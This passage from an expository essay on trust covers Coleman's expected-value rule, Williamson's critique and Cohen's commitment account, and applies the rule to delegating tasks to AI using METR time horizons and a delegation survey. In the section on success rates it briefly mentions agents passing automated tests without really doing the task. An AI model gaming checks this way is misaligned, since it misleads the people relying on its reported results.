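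James also objects that Coleman takes p as given. Saying only that A trusts B because A thinks B is trustworthy enough doesn't explain much. Coleman's account of information partly answers this by describing how trustors revise their estimates, but it does not explain what makes a trustee trustworthy. James suggests looking at how tempted the trustee is, which depends on both the incentives and the trustee's character.

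### The rule in trust-game payoffs

Snijders and Keren, in *Determinants of trust* (1999), restated the rule so that it could be read directly from the payoffs of a trust game. As James sets it out, x is the trustor's payoff if the trustee honours trust, y the payoff from not trusting, and z the payoff if the trustee abuses trust. U stands for how much each payoff is worth to the trustor. The trustor should trust if

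p > (U(y) − U(z)) / (U(x) − U(z))

The numerator is L, the difference between the payoff from not trusting and the payoff from being let down. The denominator is L + G, the difference between the best payoff and the worst. With the trust game's payoffs, and assuming every dollar is worth the same, the formula gives (10 − 8)/(15 − 8) = 2/7, as before. James mistakenly calls the denominator the potential gain, but dividing by the gain alone would give a threshold of 2/5.

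Bohnet and Zeckhauser describe the fraction as the probability at which a risk-neutral person would be indifferent between trusting and not trusting. Evans and Krueger (2014), in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, used it as a measure of risk when testing how closely people follow the rule. At a risk of 0.25, a trustor can reasonably go ahead with a one in three chance of being repaid, while at a risk of 0.75 the trustor needs a better than three in four chance.

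This version has two advantages over Coleman's. The payoff from not trusting appears in the formula, so the reader doesn't have to remember to subtract it. And because U measures what a result is worth to the trustor, it can include things other than money. James reports that Snijders and Keren used it to study the regret that trustors feel when they have trusted the wrong person. If regret makes getting back 8 dollars feel like getting back 6, the threshold rises from 0.29 to 4/9, or 0.44, although the amounts of money are the same.

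Snijders and Keren measured the trustee's temptation separately, as the extra payoff from abusing trust rather than honouring it, relative to the range of the payoffs. Temptation should affect the trustor's decision only by lowering p, just as the shipowner's affairs mattered to Hambros only because they affected his likelihood of repaying.

### An act or a belief

Gambetta treats trust as a belief about what someone will do, whereas Coleman holds that a person places trust by handing something over. Fehr (2009), in *On the Economics and Biology of Trust*, prefers Coleman's definition and defends it with an example from the trust game. A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the trustee will share and sends the money, while B thinks the chance is 0.4 and keeps it. Fehr says that B would trust more under a definition based purely on belief, but that A is the one who trusts, because trusting means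 being willing to make oneself vulnerable to another person.

This works against a definition like Bauer's, which equates trust with the estimate. It works less well against Gambetta, who also uses "trust" for an estimate above the trustor's threshold. Since both estimates are above 0.29, B must be more cautious than A and have a higher threshold, so Gambetta could agree that A trusts the other player and B does not.

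If the business were worth £2 million to Hambros, the threshold would be 0.09, and under Coleman's rule the manager should lend even to a man he thought would default nine times out of ten. Coleman would count this as placing trust in the man, although most people would call it a gamble on someone the manager distrusted.

The two accounts are still compatible. Coleman's p is Gambetta's probability, and Coleman's formula gives the threshold that Gambetta only described. By this formula, a larger stake calls for more confidence only if the gain does not grow in proportion, or if the larger loss hurts more than its size suggests. Gambetta is easily misread as saying that it always does. For example, Peter, with p at 0.8, would lend John 20 euros but not 2,000. If John's goodwill is worth 10 euros to Peter after the small loan and 100 after the large one, the thresholds are 0.67 and 0.95, and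 Peter is right about both loans. But if the goodwill from the large loan were worth 1,000 euros, its threshold would also be 0.67, and he should make the loan.

The formula also explains why the threshold is zero for Gambetta's patient with only one surgeon within reach. If she will die without the operation, a failed operation leaves her no worse off, so L is zero. Her case also lacks the fourth feature on Coleman's list, so he too would have reason to say that she was not placing trust in the surgeon.

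### Changing the trustor's estimates

The trustor's figures for p, G and L are estimates, and the trustee may try to influence them. Gabbay and Leenders say that Coleman mentioned this only in passing. They spent over a year studying it by observing and interviewing people at a network-marketing firm. The firm, which they call INC, sold water and air filters through independent agents, who also earned commission on the sales of anyone they recruited. Recruits had to put in time and effort, sell door to door and try to enlist friends and relatives, and many were afraid of losing those friends.

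The recruiters' stories affected every part of the calculation. Stuart, an agent from New Jersey, told his audience that he made about 170,000 dollars a year. If a recruit believes this and thinks he is risking 10,000 dollars' worth of time, his threshold is 10/180, or about 0.06, so he has reason to join even if he doubts nearly everything else he has heard. Edward, from New Hampshire, compared the business to a gold mine with more gold than one person could use, which anyone would want to share with those closest to him. This comparison turned the cost of pestering friends into the pleasure of doing them a favour. Recruiters also reduced L by saying that a friend who turned away over the business was no real friend.

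Gabbay and Leenders explain the effect on p by treating p as the share of the relevant information that is favourable. Suppose a recruit has heard ten things about network marketing and only three are good, so that p is 0.3. One recruiter admitted that he had worked hard for little money at Amway, a much larger firm, and then explained how different INC was. If he persuades the recruit that four of the seven bad things apply only to Amway, three of the remaining six are good and p rises to 0.5, even though the recruit has learned nothing new about INC.

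Other recruiters relied on someone else's trustworthiness. Chen, a former professor, described how an air filter had helped his asthmatic wife to sleep. Gabbay and Leenders argue that he was in effect asking listeners to trust his wife, who had nothing to sell. Many speakers began with their own doubts, which matched the listener's, and then described a later success. Speakers also made promises about the future, which no listener could check.

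Gabbay and Leenders do not judge whether the recruiters were honest, but they found that recruiters told themselves the same stories to keep up their own confidence. They maintain that a recruit who is won over remains entirely rational, because he still compares pG with (1 − p)L. This is true only in the weak sense in which someone who foolishly trusts a swindler can be rational. They recorded what recruiters said and worked out which part of the formula each story would affect, but they did not measure recruits' estimates before and after, so the study is better evidence of how recruiters try to persuade people than of how far they succeed.

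Coleman's advice to seek information gives little protection if most of the information comes from the trustee. A recruit who asked Stuart for more details would probably get another story. He would do better to ask people who had left the firm what they had earned, and he should be especially careful when the promised gain is so large that p hardly seems to matter.

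## Applying Coleman's rule to tasks delegated to AI

Coleman's examples all concern people, but his rule uses only a probability, a gain and a loss. Someone deciding whether to delegate a task to an AI system can estimate all three, sometimes more easily than the Hambros manager could.

### The terms of the bet

When the trustee is an AI system, p is the probability that it will do the task well enough for the trustor's purposes. This accounts for every way it could fail, including misreading instructions, inventing facts and going offline halfway through. The trustor still measures G and L against her outside option, which might be doing the task herself, paying a person, using another system or leaving the task undone. The money she spends on the AI system and the time she spends explaining the task to it lower G and raise L. L also includes the time it takes to find and repair a bad result.

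The shopkeeper who was thinking of handing over her customers' complaints could work this out for refund requests alone. Answering one takes time worth 10 euros to her. A good reply from the system saves her that time, so G is 10. A bad reply, such as one that promises money she doesn't owe, costs her 210 euros on average. She still saves the 10 euros' worth of time, so L is 200 and the threshold is 200/210, or 0.952. If p is 0.9, delegating one reply is worth

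0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 euros

and she should keep answering refund requests herself. Questions about opening hours take her just as long, but a wrong answer costs only 15 euros, so L is 5. Delegating one of those is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.50 euros, with the same system and the same p.

These figures assume that she never makes mistakes herself. Suppose that late in the evening she gets 5 refund replies in 100 wrong, and that her mistakes cost as much as the system's. The system gets 10 wrong, so delegating adds 5 mistakes per 100 replies. Those mistakes cost her an average of 10.50 euros per reply, while delegating saves her 10 euros of time. The two options are almost equal, and the threshold has fallen from 0.952 to 0.902. If she got 6 in 100 wrong, delegating would be the better choice.

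This example illustrates most of the case for the expected-value view. The shopkeeper can decide about one kind of task at a time, without a general opinion on whether AI systems deserve trust or a view on whether a program has intentions. Even someone who thinks software can be neither honest nor dishonest can count how often its replies are right. She can also test the system on a hundred old refund requests in an afternoon, whereas Hambros could hardly have tried out the shipowner on a hundred loans.

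Coleman's rule also helps people avoid refusing to use a system because it sometimes errs, without asking how often they err themselves, or relying on one because it is nearly always right, without asking what happens when it isn't. If the bet isn't worth taking, the trustor can see what she would have to change. For example, a better system would raise p, and a cap on the refunds it can promise would lower L. Even someone who denies that any of this is trust could use the rule to decide what to delegate.

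### Time horizons as break-even points

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced a measure that fits Coleman's rule well. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. When an AI agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the expert.

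Each horizon is the break-even task length for a particular ratio of L to G. L might equal G for a rough draft that wastes as much time if it is bad as it saves if it is good. The threshold L/(L + G) is then 0.5, so delegating a task as long as the 50% horizon breaks even. L might be four times G for a change to a live website that saves an hour if it works and takes four hours to repair if it doesn't. The threshold is then 0.8, and the break-even length is the 80% horizon.

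On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Whether it was worth delegating tasks of several hours to the model, or only tasks of under half an hour, therefore depended on the stakes.

The statistical model in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) makes it possible to work out the edge for other stakes. METR assumes that the probability of success falls along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of the task's length rises. If t is the length of the task and h the model's 50% horizon, the odds of success are

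p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where β is a number that measures how steeply success falls off with length. Coleman's rule compares these same odds with L/G, so a trustor should delegate if

t < h × (G/L)^(1/β)

The two horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 imply that β is about 0.58, which gives the following limits.

| Loss compared with gain | p must exceed | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|---|
| L = G | 0.50 | 4 h 49 min |
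| L = 2G | 0.67 | about 1 h 30 min |
| L = 4G | 0.80 | 27 min |
| L = 10G | 0.91 | under 6 min |
| L = 20G | 0.95 | under 2 min |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small increase in the required p greatly shortens the longest acceptable task. The last two rows are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

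Newer models have much longer horizons, but their 50% and 80% horizons remain far apart. On a larger set of tasks, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14 and a half hours and its 80% horizon at just over an hour. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster after 2024, so an estimate of p based on last year's model is probably too low.

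### What a success rate leaves out

A person can't simply read p for her own work off METR's chart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps the chart, gives several reasons:

- The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.
- The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Most real jobs involve other people and vaguer aims, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.
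- The people METR timed had no background in the project. An 8-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in 8 hours, and someone who already knew the project might take much less time.
- Success means passing an automatic test. When METR judged the work as a whole, performance dropped substantially.

METR's reviewers also look for runs in which an agent passed without really doing the task, and re-score them. A customer has no such reviewers, and she is most likely to accept a bad result when it looks right.

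The benchmark also contains no information about L. An agent that fails one of METR's tasks harms nobody, whereas the same failure in a company's payroll system could leave staff unpaid. The person delegating has to estimate L herself, and the table above shows how much the decision depends on it.

Even within METR's own tasks, a 50% success rate can be an average over tasks with very different chances of success. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who doesn't know which group her task belongs to is right to put p at about 0.5. But if the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a second attempt after a failure has only about a one in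 six chance of working. If L equals G, handing over all such tasks would roughly break even, while handing over only those the agent always completes would gain G every time.

### Average and local reliability

The economist Joshua Gans builds a theory around this unevenness in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). A "jagged" system does very well on one task and fails on another that looks much the same. A user cares how reliable the system is on her task, but she usually sees only its average reliability.

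Gans's delegation rule is a relative of Coleman's. Let B be the value of a correct answer, B₀ the value of the outside option and c the cost of each unit of error. Write σ²(x) for the expected size of the error on task x, which Gans measures as a squared distance from the correct answer. Using the system is worth B − cσ²(x), so the user should rely on it when

σ²(x) ≤ q, where q = (B − B₀)/c

Here q is the error she can tolerate, and it shrinks as the loss from a mistake grows. Coleman's rule takes the same form if we write the expected value of trusting as G − (1 − p)(G + L). The trustor should then delegate when the chance of failure, 1 − p, is below G/(G + L). For refund replies this is 10/210, so the shopkeeper can tolerate just under 5 failures in 100. Gans's model also allows an answer to be wrong by a little or a lot, whereas Coleman's trustee either succeeds or fails.

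Gans pictures tasks as points along a line. The system has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest known ones, so its error is small near a known point and largest in the middle of a wide gap. He compares this to a bridge whose pylons are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If spans over 6 metres are unsafe, an engineer who reports the average of 5 will mislead her about the risk.

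If the known points fall at random, the gap around a typical task is twice the average gap, which doubles the expected error compared with an estimate based on the average gap. An organisation that relies on a benchmark with one question per gap will therefore adopt some systems that lose money on its workers' tasks. Adding known points doesn't remove this difference. With twice as many pylons, the spans are 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones.

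Gans does not test this theory on real systems. The factor of two depends on his assumptions about where the known points fall and how the benchmark samples them. An evaluation that samples the tasks people actually bring does not have this bias. The shopkeeper's old complaints are such a sample, so her 0.9 is a better guide than a published score as long as next month's complaints resemble last year's. Her 0.9 is still an average over easy and hard complaints.

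Gans says that organisations in high-stakes work want strong evidence that a particular use is safe, not just a good average performance, because of legal liability, the cost of verification and the damage one bad failure can do. In his model, they add a margin for uncertainty to their estimate of the error and delegate only if the total is within q.

Part of this caution follows from expected value. Failures differ in cost, so the system with the better average score can be the worse bet. A system that gets 1 reply in 100 wrong, at 1,000 euros a mistake, costs its owner 10 euros per reply on average, while one that gets 5 in 100 wrong, at 100 euros a mistake, costs 5 euros per reply. Gans similarly shows that users with high stakes may prefer a steadier system to one with a smaller average error but worse extremes.

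Demanding a safety margin goes further than Coleman's rule. Suppose a company thinks that p for refund replies is between 0.93 and 0.99, with a best estimate of 0.96. Since 0.96 is above the threshold of 0.952, a risk-neutral trustor should delegate. A cautious company would wait until it could rule out 0.93. Waiting may be sensible if a run of bad replies could ruin the company, but it reflects a preference about risk that isn't part of Coleman's rule. Gans presents this behaviour as a regularity and builds it into his model without testing it. Elsewhere in the paper he describes organisations that buy on strong benchmark averages and end up with frustrated staff, so he evidently doesn't think all organisations are this cautious.

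Waiting also has a drawback. An organisation that uses a system only for tasks it already knows are safe to delegate may never find out that a new version has become good at other tasks, much as Gambetta's distrustful lender never sees a villager repay.

### Checking the work

A user who could see the pylons would cross the short spans and avoid the long ones. In practice, people often find out whether the system has done a task well by looking at the result. Suppose the shopkeeper reads each refund reply before it goes out. Reading one costs her 2 euros' worth of time, and she notices 90% of the bad ones. When she finds one, she writes the reply herself, as she would have done without the system, so a caught failure costs nothing beyond the reading. If k is the cost of the check and r the share of failures it catches, delegating with a check is worth

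pG − (1 − p)(1 − r)L − k

With her figures, this is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 − 2 = 9 − 2 − 2 = 5 euros, compared with −11 euros without the check. The check also lowers the threshold for p from 0.952 to 0.733.

| p | Delegate without checking | Delegate and check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −53.00 | −1.00 | Answer herself |
| 0.90 | −11.00 | 5.00 | Delegate and check |
| 0.95 | −0.50 | 6.50 | Delegate and check |
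| 0.98 | 5.80 | 7.40 | Delegate and check |
| 0.99 | 7.90 | 7.70 | Delegate without checking |

Checking, like information about a borrower in Coleman's example, is worth most when p is near the original threshold, which here is 0.952. In Gans's model, too, human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough to use without it.

The result depends on the check being cheap and effective. With the other figures unchanged, she would be better off writing the replies herself if reading one cost more than 7 euros, or if she caught fewer than 65% of the bad ones. This limits the benefit of delegating work that takes as long to check as to do. A lawyer who has to read every case cited in a brief, for example, may save little by having a system write it. If the shopkeeper also rejects a tenth of the good replies by mistake, the value falls from 5 euros to 4.10. Her catch rate may also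 drop as the system improves, because it is hard to read the hundredth good reply as carefully as the first.

The check also has to come before the harm. If the system can pay out refunds itself, reading its messages the next morning will reveal the bad refunds but won't bring the money back. Only failures she catches in time count towards r.

If trust is the probability she assigns, the shopkeeper does not trust the system less when she checks its work. Gambetta's definition requires only that she make her estimate before she can monitor the action, and her estimate is 0.9 whether or not she later reads the reply.

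But Gambetta also uses "trust" for a probability high enough to act on, and checking changes that threshold. The shopkeeper would need a probability of 0.952 to trust the system to answer refund requests, but only 0.733 to trust it to draft answers for her to read. At 0.9, she trusts it only with the drafts. Delegating with checks therefore takes less trust, but someone who checks doesn't necessarily have less. A manager may have a careful accountant's figures audited because an error would be very expensive.

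Some of the trust also moves to the checker. Getting about 99 in 100 of the final replies right depends on the shopkeeper's attention as well as on the system. If she pays a clerk to read the replies, or uses another AI system, she has a new trustee with its own p. A second system that tends to make the same mistakes as the first will catch fewer of them than its general accuracy suggests.

If a check caught every failure in time, the user would need very little trust. With the cost still at 2 euros, the system would have to be right only one time in five to be worth using, and the most the user could lose would be 2 euros. Coleman's trustor gives up control before learning the result, whereas a shopkeeper who reads every reply before it goes out hands over the drafting but still controls what the customer sees.

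### What people want to delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about delegating tasks to AI between April and July 2026. All of the respondents had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each respondent one randomly chosen scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 answers. In the main question, they asked respondents to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely and to say how much of it they would want the system to do, from none (0) to all of it (4).

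The average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of answers were "none". Overall, 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none". On average, respondents trusted AI agents less than human workers, but trusted a team of a person and an AI about as much as a human worker.

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated each factor's relationship to how much automation people wanted, holding the other factors constant. Trust in the AI agent had the strongest relationship. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 more points on the automation scale. People also wanted more automation if they expected to save money, had used AI for the task before, or were happy to let the AI take the lead. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the other factors were accounted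 for.

The findings about trust and savings are what we would expect from Coleman's rule, if we take trust as a rough stand-in for p and savings as part of G. It is less clear why people did not want less automation for tasks that mattered more to their own long-term well-being or to people they cared about. One explanation is that people have more to gain as well as more to lose from important tasks, so L/G may not change. Another is that respondents had already taken the stakes into account when they said how much they trusted the AI. They rated their level of trust, which is not the same as estimating how often the system would succeed.

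Respondents also said what they would pay. Under the rule, the most someone should pay to delegate a task is the expected value of delegating it, which rises with p. People who trusted the AI more were more often willing to pay something. But among those who would pay, expected savings predicted the amount and trust did not. Many may have named a price typical of apps, since the median was 10 dollars for a single payment and 5 dollars a month for a subscription.

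Many respondents wanted something between doing a task themselves and handing it over. The survey requested written comments only from people open to some automation. About two-thirds of the usable answers included a request for help or collaboration, nearly half included a request for the AI to do the task itself, and a quarter included both. One respondent wanted checked delegation, with an agent that would find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", which is the step that is awkward to undo.

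The other factor that reduced the wish to delegate was worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI did the task. People would lose what Wheeler and colleagues call the experiential value of human involvement, meaning the value of taking part in an activity beyond its result. The effect was small, with a difference of about 0.3 on the automation scale between people who were not at all worried and those who were extremely worried, compared with about 1.9 between the lowest and highest levels of trust. The respondents were mostly at ease with AI and judged descriptions of tasks they had not handed over, so the figures may not hold for other people or for real use.

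Experiential value belongs in the outside option. Suppose a man writes to his sister every week. A system that wrote the letters would save him time worth 10 euros, so G is 10. A bad letter would cost him 20 euros' worth of embarrassment and repair, so L is 20 and the threshold is 20/30, or 0.67. Now suppose that he enjoys writing, and that this is worth E to him. He gives up E whether the system's letter is good or bad, so it lowers G by E and raises L by E. The threshold becomes

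(L + E)/(L + G)

If E is 4 euros, the threshold is 0.8. If E is 10 euros, the threshold is 1, so he would have no reason to delegate even to a system that never failed. If he wrongly counted E only as part of L, as though he lost the pleasure of writing only when the letter went wrong, the threshold would be 30/40, or 0.75, and he would conclude that he should let a fairly good system write to his sister. Wheeler and colleagues similarly observe that people won't necessarily want more automation just because systems have become more capable.

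He could still have a system remind him of birthdays and correct his spelling, if he doesn't enjoy those parts. E is hard to estimate, because he may not know what the letters are worth to him until he has stopped writing them for a while.

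## The objection that a calculated bet is not trust

Oliver Williamson accepted Coleman's account of how the Hambros manager decided but objected to calling the decision trust. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), he promised a "relentless application of calculative economic reasoning" to the idea of trust and concluded that people who study commerce would do better without the word.

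### Williamson's case

Williamson worked in transaction cost economics, which studies the costs of doing business with other people, such as finding a partner, agreeing on terms and making sure the other side keeps to them. Heim (2013), in *How much Trust can Economists Cope with?*, explains its two main assumptions. The first is that people try to act rationally but know too little and think too slowly to write a contract that covers everything. The second is that they may lie or cheat when it benefits them. A sensible firm therefore protects itself in advance, for example with a penalty for ending a contract early or an agreed way of settling disputes.

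Williamson called behaviour of this kind "calculative". Cohen quotes his definition, which has four parts. The parties

- know the possible results and how probable each one is;
- take precautions that are worth their cost, and look for ways to increase the benefits;
- go ahead only if they expect a net gain;
- choose, if they have several possible partners, the one who offers the largest net gain.

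The third part is Coleman's rule. The second and fourth describe what Coleman's trustor would do anyway, because precautions lower L and another partner is an outside option. So Williamson was not offering a rival theory of how people choose.

Williamson argued that Hambros lent to the shipowner because it knew him better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business with him. In his view, those facts explain the loan, and "invoking trust merely muddies the waters".

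He took the same view of people who help each other without charge. If unpaid help is the most efficient arrangement, and people who fail to return it suffer for it, then "appeal to trust adds nothing", in a phrase that the sociologist Lucien Karpik quotes. By this reasoning, the farmer who baled a stranger's hay was contributing to a kind of mutual insurance.

Williamson claimed that the word "trust" is redundant at best, and sometimes misleading, when people use it for commercial dealings that calculation explains. He also claimed that "calculative trust is a contradiction in terms". These claims rely on different meanings of "trust". The word is redundant if it means a good bet, as Coleman's usage suggests. Calculative trust is a contradiction if "trust" has its ordinary meaning, because a person who is only calculating does not trust anyone in that sense.

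Williamson's charge that the word "trust" is redundant is stronger against Coleman than against Gambetta. In Gambetta's account, "trust" can name one input to the calculation, the probability that another person will act as hoped. A banker who must also consider interest rates and security may find a word for that input useful. Williamson could answer that "probability of repayment" names the same input, but his stronger objection to Gambetta is that "trust" may mislead by suggesting something more.

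Cohen notices two gaps in the argument. When Williamson calls the word "trust" redundant, he is describing dealings protected by safeguards, but the Hambros loan had none. Williamson also did not work out the bank's expected return and show that it justified the risk. He assumed that calculation best explains how bankers behave, then found an example that could fit. The missing figures matter because the loan was a good bet only if the shipowner's business was worth enough to Hambros. We cannot infer a calculation from the manager's decision to lend.

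### Family, friends and the innocent

Williamson did think that real trust might exist. He called it personal trust and confined it to family, friends and lovers, adding "if it obtains at all". It has three marks:

- The trustor does not monitor the trustee.
- The trustor is disposed to forgive, and explains away a lapse as an accident or a misunderstanding.
- The relationship is on all-or-none terms. The trustor does not keep an estimate that rises and falls with each new piece of evidence.

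A husband who kept a running estimate of his wife's fidelity would lack the first and third marks of this kind of trust. Williamson cited the philosopher Robert Nozick, who said that being willing to "trade up" to a better partner already devalues love. Heim explains that a spouse who betrays this trust has to reform, because doing a little better next time will not repair it.

Williamson also noticed that couples who don't calculate get more out of their marriages. He inferred that they have a calculated reason not to calculate, and he described their trust as only "nearly" non-calculative. Heim objects that Williamson must accept either that some trust is free of calculation or that all trust involves it, in which case the exception for family and friends is only apparent.

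Williamson also had a practical reason for wanting social scientists to stop talking about trust in business. He wrote that describing commerce in inaccurate, friendly terms helps the cynics, "since only the innocents are taken in". An innocent who believes that business runs on trust will give up the precautions a cynic wants him to give up. The recruits at INC, whose recruiters told them that a gold mine is something to share with loved ones, might have been safer thinking about risk.

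Talk of calculation could also do harm. The legal scholar Richard Craswell used the word "spillover" for the danger that people who calculate in most areas of life may become unable to stop at home. Cohen adds that people who believe business allows only calculation may lose the ability to trust each other there as well. Williamson and his critics were both guessing about how people respond to a word.

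### Modelling people as if they calculated

In *On the Uses of "Trust"*, a comment published in the same issue as Williamson's article, Craswell (1993) accepted the calculative model but questioned the exception for family and friends. How people see their own relationship can differ from how an outside observer explains their behaviour. A woman may look after her sick husband because she thinks it is the decent thing to do, and never ask what she gets out of it. But if she always does what a calculating person would have done, an economist can explain her behaviour with the simpler calculative theory and ignore her motives. It may be wrong for her to think of the marriage as a series of bets, but this doesn't show that the economist is wrong to model it as one.

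Heim compares this with an example from the economist Milton Friedman. The leaves on a tree are arranged as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. This hypothesis predicts where the leaves will be, although nobody thinks leaves try to do anything.

Other rational-choice theorists can give the same reply to the objection that a bet is not trust, saying that their theory is about conduct and that it doesn't matter to them what "trust" means. This is a good answer to someone who complains that he has never felt he was betting on his friends. It is a weaker defence of the probability account as a definition of trust, for three reasons.

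Gambetta can't easily argue that mental states don't matter, because he defines trust as a subjective probability, which is a belief in the trustor's mind.

Craswell's argument also depends on people always acting as a calculating person would. In the experiments that Evans and Krueger reviewed, trustors gave too little weight to the chance of repayment. In such cases, the calculative theory is simpler but less accurate.

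Finally, two people can do the same thing for different reasons and then act differently when circumstances change. One shop assistant doesn't steal from the till because a camera is watching it, while another doesn't because the money isn't his. An observer who records only what they do has no reason to expect them to act differently if the camera breaks.

According to Heim, Williamson (1993) broadly agreed with Craswell in *Calculated Trust, a Reply to Craswell's Comment on Williamson*. He remarked that people see calculation as a threat to "user-friendly" words and fear that trust will not survive close examination, but he thought scholars should examine it anyway. In 2012 he still recommended keeping the word "trust" for close personal relationships and treating commercial ones as matters of risk.

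By agreeing with Craswell, Williamson made it harder to argue that trust has no place in business. If an observer can model both a marriage and a loan as calculation, then the marriage differs in how the couple think about each other, and some business partners may think about each other in a similar way.

### Trusting for calculated reasons

Cohen accepts both of Williamson's claims but thinks people in business can still trust each other. He separates two questions that Williamson treated as one: what trust is, and why a person trusts in a particular case. The answer to each may or may not involve calculation, which gives four combinations.

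| Reasons for trusting | Trust as a calculated bet | Trust as something else |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated | A banker studies the accounts and judges the loan a good bet | A firm relies on a supplier's word because the supplier has a good record |
| Other | A banker judges the loan a good bet on a gut feeling | A wife relies on her husband's word and wants no evidence |

Cohen thinks Williamson's argument shows that neither banker trusts the borrower, even the one who followed his gut. He applies it to much management research too. In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, based on an expectation about what that person will do. Cohen counts this as calculation, because people accept the risk when they expect to benefit. Williamson recognised trust only in cases like that of the wife, but Cohen argues that the firm can trust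 its supplier as well.

According to Cohen, A trusts B to do X when A relies on B's commitment to do X. By making the commitment, B takes on an obligation or acknowledges an existing one, and A has reason to think that B intends to meet it. B may make the commitment explicitly, as when a neighbour promises to collect A's sons from school. Other commitments come with a role. A taxi driver undertakes to drive with care, and a doctor undertakes not to recommend a drug because its maker is paying him. The doctor's patients rely on this even if they have never discussed it with him.

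A does not trust B if A relies on something that can force B to act. A firm that insists on a contract with penalties for its supplier is relying on the penalties. It may still trust the supplier in part, for example by taking its word on quality and using a contract only for the delivery date.

When a firm deals with a supplier without a contract, its reason for going ahead determines whether it is trusting or betting. If the reason is that the supplier will make a large profit by delivering, the firm is betting on the supplier's self-interest, but if the reason is that the supplier has given its word, the firm is trusting the supplier. An observer would see the same deal in either case. Cohen suggests that researchers look at which protections firms give up and then interview them about why.

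The firm can meet all four parts of Williamson's definition and still trust its supplier. It looks up how often the supplier has delivered on time, allows a little extra time in its schedule, goes ahead because it expects a profit, and picks this supplier because the others would be less profitable. None of this stops it from relying on the supplier's word. The same reasoning offers a way out of Heim's dilemma, since a couple who have good practical reasons not to keep accounts are not keeping accounts just by having those reasons.

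However, the extra time in the schedule is a precaution, and Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, for whom trusting someone means lowering one's guard and refraining from precautions. A firm that allows two spare weeks has not lowered its guard completely. Cohen could reply that spare weeks protect the firm without putting any pressure on the supplier. In Coleman's terms, they lower L, whereas a penalty raises p by giving the supplier more to lose.

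But Cohen also rules out monitoring, and some monitoring works like the spare weeks. A firm may inspect each delivery for damage because even honest suppliers make mistakes. It seems too strict to say that this firm doesn't trust its supplier.

Cohen is less convinced by Williamson's other two marks, forgiveness and all-or-none terms. A father may trust a neighbour to collect his sons and stop trusting her the first time she forgets. A man may trust his brother with everything except his car, because the brother is a careless driver. Cohen suggests that these two marks are features of friendship and marriage, and that Williamson mistook them for features of trust.

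### When the odds alone would have been enough

The hardest case for Cohen is one where the trustor would have gone ahead without any commitment. Suppose a firm should do without a contract if it thinks the supplier is more than 90% likely to deliver. The supplier needs the money and has no other buyer, and for those reasons alone the firm puts the chance at 95%. The supplier has also promised to deliver. Williamson would say that the promise doesn't change the firm's decision, so talk of trust is again redundant.

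Cohen answers that a firm without a contract is exposed to changes in the market. If another buyer appears and offers more, the supplier no longer has an interest in delivering, and the firm has only the supplier's promise. The firm trusts the supplier if it is prepared to rely on that promise, even if it never has to.

This makes the difference easier to detect than Cohen's phrase "psychological fact" suggests. When the new buyer appears, a firm that was betting on the supplier's self-interest might lower its estimate to 0.5 and demand a contract, while a firm that was also relying on the supplier's promise might lower it only to 0.92 and carry on.

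A rational-choice theorist can describe the second firm too. The firm treats the promise as evidence, its estimate is still above 0.90, and it makes the bet. To answer this, Cohen has to show that relying on a promise is more than treating it as evidence. He says the promise puts the supplier under an obligation. A barometer reading is also evidence about the future, but a barometer has no obligation to the people who rely on it.

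This helps explain what trust is, but it doesn't always tell us when someone is trusting. Cohen requires only that the trustor intentionally rely, at least in part, on the trustee's commitment and expect that it could affect what the trustee does. The Hambros manager believed the shipowner was honest and also wanted his future business. He might have lent for either reason alone, and he may not have known which one he was relying on. Cohen's definition therefore leaves open whether this loan, the best-known example of a calculated one, was a case of trust.

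### Betrayal and disappointment

Annette Baier argued in the 1980s that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. Cohen uses this distinction to test definitions of trust. A definition must imply that if A trusts B, and B lets A down without a good excuse, then B has wronged A. His own definition passes because breaking a commitment is a wrong.

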